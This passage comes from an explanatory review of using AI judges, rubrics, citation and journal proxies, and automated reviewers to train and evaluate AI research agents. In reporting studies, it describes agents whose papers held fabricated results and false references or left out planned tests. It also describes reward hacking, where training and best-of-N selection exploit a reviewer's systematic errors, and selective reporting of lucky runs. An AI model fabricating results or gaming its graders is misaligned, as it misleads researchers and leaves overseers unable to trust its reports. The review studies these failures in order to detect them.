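*reward = share of rubric items satisfied − format penalty*

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. The length limit matters because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each item and language model judges tend to favour length.

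Goel and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a smaller policy with 4 billion parameters, using Claude 4 Sonnet as the examiner. The policy's plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% afterwards. They satisfied 20.9% when the grader had no goal-specific rubric, and 19.8% when it had no general guidelines. Training the policy to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score to 3.4%, because it copied their style and began to miss explicit requirements.

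The reference solutions satisfied only 24.1% of the items, fewer than the trained policy's plans did. Goel and colleagues attribute this to vague summaries by Llama-4-Maverick. Whatever the reason, a plan that outscores the reference solution isn't necessarily better than what the original researchers did.

### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans written by the 30-billion-parameter policy before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two. The average rating rose more modestly, from 7.3 out of 10 before training to 7.9 after.

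| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The low score for feasibility probably comes from a weakness in the grader. During training, the grader's marks for efficient use of money and effort rose, while Claude 4 Sonnet's marks on the same guideline fell. After about 120 steps, the two judges' overall scores also diverged, and the plans filled with unnecessary details. The team therefore used the version from step 100.

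They could detect this overoptimisation because they had a stronger model to check the grader. A company training the world's most capable model would not have one, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts instead.

The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. In the conference version of the paper, Goel and colleagues add that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

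The team also trained policies on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative subjects. Three leading language models graded the results with rubrics, and scores rose by 12–22% relative to the untrained model. The policy trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, where it beat the policy trained on preprints. Medical papers contain little about how to train neural networks, so this policy probably learned general habits of thorough planning. Those habits are useful, but they are a small part of knowing which experiment will produce worthwhile results.

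Individual grades were noisy. Agreement between the three models' majority verdict and the experts' was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Learning from citations

Rubric rewards leave human researchers to decide which goals are novel and worthwhile. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* tries to teach a model to do this too, using a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. It defines a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations expected over all future years, and approximates this by the number received so far.

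The training data are 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and a similar date. In each pair, one paper has at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 100 and 80 citations would not qualify, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. Physics supplies 83% of the pairs and computer science about 10%.

The judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, writes out its reasoning, and picks the one it predicts will have more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, the judge sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so guessing at random would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score zero.

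| Test | Pairs | Qwen3-30B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The training papers all date from 2024 or earlier, so what the judge learned carried over to later work and to peer review. A version trained only on computer science also improved on physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%.

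General models are catching up without this training, though. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test, and on computer science it beat the trained judge by 87.5% to 83.5%. Small models also improved partly because they stopped changing their answers when the papers swapped places. One with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3%, which is far below what guessing would achieve, to 61.9%.

The first test is easier than the comparisons a judge makes in training. In each pair, one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The ideas a policy generates for one prompt are usually much closer in quality.

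### Training a model to propose ideas

The team then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train a policy. The policy receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Given a paper on whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities it started with, the policy generated a proposal to reward solutions that depart from the original model's usual paths but still look promising.

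The judge compares every pair of ideas in a group:

*reward = number of other ideas beaten / number of other ideas in the group*

In a group of eight ideas, one that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. Developers therefore need a separate comparison to tell whether the ideas are improving.

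GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on whether the trained or the untrained policy produced the idea with more potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of the votes on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later ones. When the team trained the same policy with an ordinary Qwen3 model as the judge, it still won 73.0% and 70.5%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on citations, though citation training added 8.5 points on papers from the training period and 12.5 on later ones.

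No human expert assessed the ideas. The paper acknowledges that it relied mainly on language models and suggests carrying out some of the ideas in future. A vote among three language model judges is weak evidence of real quality, because one trick fooled several such judges in the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier.

Another problem is that the abstracts of published papers a judge learns from usually report results, whereas a new idea has none. A judge that has learned to prefer abstracts with impressive results may favour proposals that predict them.

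### Learning from journals

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that citations are a poor guide to the quality of an idea because they build up over years, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unavailable to anyone deciding whether to pursue the idea. The researchers instead trained models on which journal published the work, a decision made before those citations build up.

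The researchers reduced each article to a pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, with no methods, results or names. Experts sorted the journals into four tiers, and the model had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. The researchers trained models directly on about 2,100 to 5,600 labelled examples in each of eight social sciences. Training three models in every field took about $80 in fees and 72 hours of GPU time. The best accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

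In management, they also tested people on the same 120 pitches.

| Evaluator | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading general models | 31.1% |
| Individual journal editors and board members (48) | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers (174) | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on publication records | 59.2% |

The comparison was not quite even, because the model had learned from 4,479 labelled pitches, while the experts had only their experience and a description of the tiers. Each pitch received about three expert ratings on average, and the experts' majority vote excludes 31 pitches that were tied.

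To place a pitch in one of four tiers, a judge must know where the boundaries lie as well as which pitch is better. Six of the 11 general models never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning with GRPO uses only the ranking within a group, so the gap of about 6 percentage points between these two models is a better measure of this judge's value as a reward than the 28-point gap in the table. The experts also agreed more on the order of the pitches than on their exact tiers.

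A model could also learn which topics are typical of particular journals, and so predict the tier without assessing the idea. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would do better than chance if such surface clues were enough, but an untrained model hasn't learned which topics go with which tier. When the management-trained GPT-4.1 judged pitches from the other seven fields, which have different journals, its accuracy averaged 37.9%, compared with 55.0% on management. So some of its skill carried over to other journals, but much of it didn't.

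The results also depended on wording. When the researchers shortened the pitches to brief statements, GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A policy could probably exploit a judge that depends so heavily on wording. Nobody has trained a policy on these judges, and Gong and colleagues recommend them only for sorting submissions, with human reviewers handling uncertain cases. Accuracy averaged 94.6% on the tenth of predictions that the models were most confident about.

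The judge they trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote out its reasoning before each answer, reached only 40.3%. They suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words and easier to learn from examples. General models may also need more than a pitch. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a language model's score for a full finance paper did help predict publication in a top journal.

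### How good is models' research judgement now?

Models do well at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, but there is little sign that they are better than leading researchers at choosing the problem itself.

*TastyBench* suggests that models from late 2025 were bad at judging ideas without seeing results. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all on reinforcement learning for language models, by how quickly they gained citations. Models compared short descriptions of the papers' ideas in pairs, without the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly at matching the citation ranking, and telling them to focus only on citations did not help.

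GPT-5.4 may have done better on citation pairs, where it scored 81.6%, because it is newer, read full abstracts, and judged pairs with large gaps in citations. The 38 papers in *TastyBench* were much harder to separate because they all covered similar work and had at least 20 citations each. *TastyBench* also had no human baseline, so human researchers might have done just as badly.

#### Choosing the next step

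Anthropic compared models with its own researchers at 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026. At each moment, the researcher had taken a direction that later proved to be a detour. A model received the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A second model, which could read how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of comparisons and the newer Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

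Anthropic acknowledges that the choice of moments favours the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions at 64% of detours and 20% of all other decisions, detours would have to make up more than 68% of decisions for the model to be preferred half the time overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments.

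*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares two continuations of the same task by their measured outcomes. It also checks whether a judge can pick the better step without knowing the task, because a choice that can be made that way would be a poor test of judgement.

#### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the strongest result for the models. It separates research judgement from programming by splitting the work between two agents. The model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences and defending models against hostile prompts. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

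The comparison group was 24 human experts who worked with the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. They measured judgement by how much computing time it saved:

*compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time*

The multiplier is the time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. That score is the worse of their two final scores. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

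Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores have improved less dramatically, doubling relative to the experts' scores about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. A large multiplier doesn't imply a much better final score, because progress on a task usually slows over time. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.05 to a score, and the expert finishes at 1. A model that stays 0.06 ahead throughout would reach the expert's final score 2.3 times as fast, but finish at only 1.06.

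Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and the model never has to decide what is worth studying. A contest reported by the AI company Prime Intellect suggests another limit. Agents without internet access had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, including in their choice of experiments, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

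#### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested the choice of question and the design of the study separately. For their test, SnyderBench, they gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder as examples and asked them to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI graders and PhD candidates then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published work, without knowing which was which.

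GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 were judged better than Snyder. The older models mostly compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, while the newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control create comparable groups. But most models still did worse than Snyder on the importance of the question.

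The result on design may make the models look better than they are. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for showing cause and effect have risen since. Published studies were also limited to data that existed, while a proposal can rely on data that may not.

The result on questions is also hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may lack a sense of what matters, but also that question quality in this field may not be a meaningful target. Perhaps people value some questions partly because a human chose them. If experts cannot agree on a ranking, more data from them will not give a judge a reliable standard to learn.

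### What the proxies reward besides quality

Work that many people can use soon collects more citations. *TastyBench* chose citations as its measure partly because a method that speeds up a whole field will collect them quickly. But it warns that citations may also reflect access to computing power and famous co-authors, and that published papers reveal little about ideas that failed. A policy trained on citations might learn to propose general-purpose methods in crowded areas. In one example from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, reasoning that algorithms would stay useful for longer. Lasting usefulness is a reason to expect more citations, but it is weak evidence of whether either idea is sound.

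*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports tests of its judge on 541 pairs that each shared a faculty member and 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge did not rely only on reputation or broad subject. The paper acknowledges that these checks cannot remove every bias, and that some important papers receive few citations at first. The second problem affects its test on 2025 papers, which used citation counts from July 2026, at most about 19 months after publication.

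Acceptance by a leading journal comes sooner than citations, but it depends on what editors and reviewers like. Gong and colleagues acknowledge evidence that editors and reviewers prefer incremental work and established approaches, and a model trained on their decisions may inherit these preferences. They describe a journal's tier as a record of how a field evaluates work, not as a measure of the work's merit.

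Rubric items have a different bias, towards the solution that the original researchers chose. One item for the tool-instructions goal requires the method to learn by trial and error, as people do. A plan that solved the problem another way would lose this point even if it worked better. Experts rated most of the items necessary, but they too were judging plans that nobody had carried out.

All three proxies are also hard to correct during training. A laboratory can correct a predictor with new experiments, as Lin and colleagues did, but it can't do the same with citations or journal decisions, because an idea has neither until someone has done the research and published it. Experts could grade a sample of new plans each week, but that would be expensive, and they might disagree.

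### Work that overturns the consensus

A judge trained on past consensus may still accept some radical ideas. Papers that overturned accepted views often became highly cited, so some of them will be the more-cited paper in a citation pair. But such papers are rare, and each departs from expectations in its own way, so the judge has little to generalise from. It may learn even less from journal records, because a paper that leading journals rejected appears in the data only under the lower-ranked journal that eventually published it.

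The published accuracy figures don't show how well a judge scores ideas that overturn accepted views, because papers with such ideas are too rare to affect the figures much. Success on later papers isn't strong evidence either, because most new papers extend existing work.

Gong and colleagues measured how much worse a judge performs when its training data is old. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on pitches from articles published after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. The older model rated about 50% more pitches as exceptional than it should have, apparently because journals had become more selective. Retraining can update a judge when standards change, but it can't teach the judge to value an approach that the field has not yet accepted.

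Anthropic argues that ideas that transform the field arrive years apart and that most AI progress comes from scaling systems up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, a judge that missed every transformative idea could still guide much of the work. But a policy trained on that judge's scores would gradually stop proposing unusual ideas.

Researchers could test for this by training a judge only on records from before a certain date, then giving it ideas that most experts dismissed at that time, some of which later proved right. The base model's training data would also have to end before that date, or it might include the outcomes. The judge would need to rank the ideas that proved right above the others, since giving every unpopular idea a high score would be no more useful than giving them all a low one.

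## How well do automated reviewers judge finished papers and code?

Automated reviewers match conference decisions about as well as a second committee of human reviewers does. That is a low standard, because human committees often disagree with each other. A reviewer that reads only the manuscript cannot tell whether the experiments took place. Reviewers with access to the code and logs can catch invented results, but they cost more to run, and an author can still hide failed experiments from them.

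### How often do human reviewers agree?

The two NeurIPS experiments mentioned earlier each gave about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

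The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for the more prestigious oral and spotlight presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

This disagreement limits the measured accuracy of any automated reviewer. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.586. Suppose each score is the sum of a quality that both committees perceive and an independent error. The shared quality then accounts for 58.6% of the variance in one committee's scores, and a judge that measured it perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.586) with those scores, the highest any judge could be expected to reach.

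The table also includes balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the judge accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Correlation with one committee's scores | Random pairs ranked the same way | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second committee | 0.59 | 70% | 0.66 |
| A perfect judge of the shared quality | 0.77 | 78% | about 0.77 |

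The second committee's 0.66 comes from the real decisions in 2021. The 0.77 beside it is an estimate, calculated by assuming normal distributions and an acceptance rate of 26%. It is probably slightly too high, because the same assumptions would give the second committee 0.69 instead of 0.66.

The shared quality may include biases, such as a preference for fashionable topics. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees would agree perfectly and still be wrong if both chose papers by counting each paper's references.

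Seven years after the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence, who ran it, checked how often the papers had been cited. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which may explain part of the difference. Cortes and Lawrence still conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. A judge trained to copy reviewers' scores could have the same weakness, and would then be better at steering a policy away from bad work than towards discoveries.

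### Sakana's automated reviewer

Sakana AI built an automated reviewer to evaluate papers written by its own research system. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version, in which GPT-4o read the text of a manuscript and used five rounds of self-reflection. The system had one example review to imitate and combined five reviews produced this way. It matched the conference's decisions on 70% of 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, while human committees at NeurIPS 2021 agreed with each other 73% of the time.

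The version in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, uses the newer model o4-mini. It writes five independent reviews, then acts as an area chair, the person who oversees a paper's reviewers, and makes a decision based on all five. The test used 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the model's training data, and a second set from 2025, which could not have been.

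The last column of the table gives *J*, the share of good papers accepted minus the share of bad papers accepted, as defined in the section on accuracy. Here "good" means only that the conference, or the other committee, accepted the paper.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% | 0.31 |
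| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 45% | 17% | 0.38 |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 52% | 17% | 0.31 |

The automated reviewer matches a human committee on balanced accuracy but makes the opposite kind of mistake, accepting about half of the papers that the conference rejected. It has a higher F1 score than human reviewers. F1 combines precision with the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds. This is weak evidence that it beats them, because it scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers and accepting every paper would have scored about 0.61.

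Leniency is a serious problem when good papers are rare. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers and five deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 54, including four good ones. A human committee would accept about 19, including two or three good ones.

Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards depends less on where a judge sets its threshold, since a lenient judge can still rank papers correctly. Sakana's reviewer has a positive *J*, so it could in principle guide training if its errors were random. But training would reward papers that exploit the reviewer's systematic errors, and its accuracy on papers by human researchers gives little information about those errors.

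Sakana's team used this reviewer's scores as evidence that newer models and more computing time produce better papers. Both trends may be real, but newer models also write more polished prose, and a reader of the manuscript cannot easily tell better research from better writing.

### The workshop acceptance

The team also submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

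This result shows that an AI-written paper can get past human reviewers who do not know its origin, but it is weak evidence that the system reliably produces good research. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two out of three typical papers would have been accepted. The team also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, although nobody edited the papers. When the team's own researchers reviewed the three AI-written papers, they judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

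The acceptance is also little evidence of how well the automated reviewer judges papers, because people chose the papers and other people scored them. To test the reviewer, human experts would need to grade many AI-written papers, both ones it had rated high and ones it had rated low.

### CycleResearcher: training a writer against a reviewer

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) used an automated reviewer to train a model that writes papers.

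Weng and colleagues first trained the reviewer, a model with 123 billion parameters, on papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and their human reviews. The full dataset has 4,991 papers and more than 16,000 reviews. The reviewer simulates several referees, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores. The writers, models with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, learned to write from 12,696 published machine-learning papers. Weng and colleagues say this first stage took about a month on 32 H100 chips.

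In each round of the training loop, the writer received the reference lists of recent papers and wrote three new papers from each list. The reviewer scored all three. Training then made the writer more likely to produce the highest-scoring paper and less likely to produce the lowest-scoring one. The next round started with the updated writer.

To save time, the team had the writer make up its experimental results. The reviewer therefore had no code or logs to check, and the reward depended entirely on how convincing the paper looked.

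#### How good was the reviewer?

The automated reviewer's average squared error against the scores of the other human referees was 1.43, compared with 2.34 for an individual human. However, a program can have a lower error than a human referee without telling good papers from bad ones. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of NeurIPS scores into shared quality (1.28), each referee's general strictness (0.24) and each referee's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). With these values, a referee's expected squared error against the average of three others is about 2.0, while a program that gave every paper the average score would have an error of about 1.8.

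Accuracy on decisions is harder to achieve this way, and there the reviewer did slightly worse than individual experts, with 74.2% compared with 75.4%.

#### What happened to the papers?

| Papers | Automated reviewer's average score | Human experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 12B writer before reinforcement learning | 5.1 | – |
| 12B writer after reinforcement learning | 5.4 | – |
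| 12B writer, best of 100 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Preprints by human researchers | 5.2 | – |
| Papers accepted by conferences | 5.7 | 6.4 |

The two scores for accepted papers come from different sets of papers. The automated reviewer scored papers from several conferences, and the human average covers papers accepted at ICLR 2024.

Reinforcement learning raised the 12-billion-parameter writer's average score from the automated reviewer that supplied the rewards by only 0.24. Choosing the best of 100 papers raised it much more, to well above the average for accepted papers. Three experts in language processing gave ten papers chosen this way an average score of 4.8, below the average of 5.5 for all submissions to ICLR 2024.

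The experts may have been stricter than the automated reviewer, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because their scores were 0.7 points lower than the reviewer's for The AI Scientist's papers and 2.2 points lower for the best-of-100 papers. Selection favours papers that the reviewer overrates, as in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues. Weng and colleagues did not have experts grade unselected papers, so selection may still have improved real quality somewhat.

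### Training the reviewer itself

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve the reviewer. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, did this with a model of 7 billion parameters that searches for related papers before writing its review. Half of the reward came mainly from how close the model's rating was to the average human rating:

*rating reward = e^(−(human rating − model's rating)² / 2σ²)*

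Here *σ* controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The other half of the reward came from a second language model, which compared the new review with a reference review and gave 1 if it chose the new review and 0 otherwise.

When the team used the rating reward alone, without the second model's verdict, the reviews became generic. The team also had to train the reviewing model on example reviews first, because otherwise it gave nearly every paper a rating of about 6.

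Zeng and colleagues trained an automated reviewer with reinforcement learning, which raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.335 to 0.634 on 472 papers from ICLR 2025. These papers were easier to rank than a typical batch because they covered the rating scale evenly, whereas real submissions cluster in the middle, so the result can't be compared with the ceiling of 0.77. Zeng and colleagues did not use the reviewer to train a research policy.

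A reviewer can also adapt to a project without training. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes new instructions for its reviewer at the start of each project. These might stress causal rigour in epidemiology or novelty in a search for biological mechanisms. The system switches the reviewer off while the agent explores the data and on when the agent tests specific hypotheses. This lets the agent develop early ideas before they are judged, but a reviewer that receives only the later work may have no record of how many ideas the agent tried first.

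### Giving the reviewer the code and logs

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reviewer misses when it reads only the manuscript. Its system, ResearchArena, had three coding agents carry out whole projects on 13 computer science topics. The agents were Claude Code running on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. Each agent tried every topic three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

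Claude Code's papers looked competitive when the Stanford Agentic Reviewer judged the manuscripts alone. They averaged 5.45, compared with 5.59 for a sample of accepted ICLR 2025 papers and 5.34 for a sample of rejected ones.

That difference of 0.25 is much smaller than the difference of 1.52 in human referees' scores for the same papers. If the tool's scores follow bell curves, it would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. A high score from the tool is therefore weak evidence of quality, even for papers with honest results.

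Each of the three agents then reviewed all 117 papers, with read-only access to the author's code, logs and results. They were told to compare every number in a paper's tables with the saved results, check that the code implemented the method, and look up the references.

Separately, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files, concentrating on problems that they could verify. They found three main kinds of failure:

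- **Fabricated results.** The paper's numbers or settings did not match the files, or the references were false.
- **Underpowered experiments.** The agent used one small dataset, one model size or one random seed where the claim needed more.
- **Mismatch between plan and execution.** The agent left out a comparison or test that it had planned.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
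| Average score, text only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match its files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Mismatch between plan and execution | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers had access to the files. A Kimi Code paper on privacy had the largest drop, from 5.3 when reviewed on its text to zero from all three reviewers who had the files.

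#### How much of the drop came from seeing the files?

Scores dropped by about 0.7 points on average, but the reviewers also used different models and instructions from the text-only tool. The reviewers' average scores differed from each other by far more, with Codex giving 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. With Kimi Code alone, access to the files would have appeared to raise the scores.

A fair comparison would have the same model review each paper both with and without the files, and would include papers by human researchers. The reviewers with file access scored only AI-written papers, so nobody knows how far a typical human paper's score would have fallen.

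The changes in the agents' relative scores are better evidence, because all three faced the same reviewers. Codex's papers rarely contradicted their files, and their scores fell the least, which cut Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09. Scores also fell more in subjects that needed GPUs, where experiments are harder to run correctly.

Problems did not always lower a paper's score, even when reviewers had access to its files. One Claude Code paper on compilers claimed results on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Reviewers with file access gave it 5.33, slightly below its text-only score of 5.6, even though their instructions made such a mismatch grounds for automatic rejection.

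Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. Their reviewers' threshold for acceptance was 8, which is stricter than ICLR's in practice, since human referees gave its accepted papers an average of 6.54. But the best of the 117 papers averaged 6.0, so the conclusion also holds by ICLR's standard.

### PaperBench: grading replications with a rubric tree

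Much of the difficulty of reviewing is deciding what to check. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) removed that difficulty with detailed rubrics prepared in advance. The OpenAI researchers gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, another leading conference, and asked them to reproduce the results without the original code.

One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which is a tree. The top of the tree is the whole replication, the branches are its main contributions, and each leaf is a specific requirement that passes or fails. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a paper has two contributions with weights 2 and 1, a submission that scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second gets (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3, or 67%.

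The three types of leaves cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Before grading, the system reruns the submission on a clean machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off typed-in numbers as results.

The automated judge grades one leaf of the rubric at a time. For each one, it reads the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files. To measure its accuracy, the team had people grade five partial replications and compared the judge's verdicts with theirs.

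| Model used as judge | F1 score | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one submission. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be cheaper and more accurate.

A judge that is about 83% accurate on single leaves can still rank whole submissions usefully. Suppose it is wrong about 17% of the leaves that should pass and 17% of those that should fail. A submission that meets 20% of the requirements would then score about 30%, and one that meets 60% would score about 57%. The judge would understate the difference between them but rank them correctly. With hundreds of leaves, random errors largely average out, but systematic errors would remain. Starace and colleagues had not tested the judge on submissions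 designed to fool it, which is the most important test for use in training.

A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code, without running it, for about $10 per submission. For the model o1, the correlation between this score and the full benchmark's score was only 0.48. Evidently, code that looks right to a judge often fails to produce the right result.

PaperBench's method does not transfer easily to new research. Each rubric took several weeks to write, even though the results of the paper being replicated were already known and one of that paper's authors helped. An open-ended project has no known results to base a rubric on.

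### Does checking the code repair text-only review?

Checking the code and data fixes some of the weaknesses of text-only review. A reviewer with these files can catch invented numbers, baselines that the agent never ran and methods that the code does not implement. Text-only reviewers miss these unless the paper contradicts itself. In Maier's study of 936 agents, described earlier, the agents also reliably found mistakes when they ran the code.

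| Problem | Manuscript only | Code and logs | New runs with different random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number does not match the results | Rarely visible | Visible | Visible |
| Claimed experiment never ran | Rarely visible | Visible | Visible |
| Good result came from luck | Rarely visible | Visible if the logs include repeats | Usually visible |
| Author deleted failed experiments | Hidden | Hidden | Partly visible |
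| Comparison is with a weak baseline | Visible to an expert | Visible to an expert | No more visible |

#### What it costs

Grading one paper at PaperBench's price of $66 would cost about seven times what ResearchArena spent to produce one. Choosing the best of 100 papers would cost $6,600. Grading 25,600 papers in a training run, the number of proposals in the earlier examples, would cost about $1.7 million, not counting experiments. The predictions that Lin and colleagues used as rewards cost less than $900. A laboratory could save money by grading every paper on its text and inspecting only a sample, but the policy might then learn to produce papers whose text scores well but that fail inspection. Inspecting the highest-scoring papers would make this harder, for the same reason that testing top-rated proposals helped Lin and colleagues.

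According to *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), conferences seldom review code thoroughly because someone has to rebuild the software environment, run the code and often spend a long time debugging it. Many conferences lack enough reviewers to do this.

Better records would make papers easier to check. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examined 8,921 PaperBench requirements and found that published papers systematically leave out details needed to write the code. It proposes that researchers publish a structured package that an AI agent can run, so that software handles the objective checks and human reviewers concentrate on judgement. Each claim in such a package comes with its conditions and a statement of what would disprove it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds tests that let a program decide whether the evidence passes.

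#### What stays hidden

A reviewer can check the files perfectly and still miss selective reporting. If an agent tries 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the agent keeps only that run, the code works, the log is genuine and every number matches. Rerunning that experiment with new random seeds would usually expose the lucky result, but it would take as much computing time as the original.

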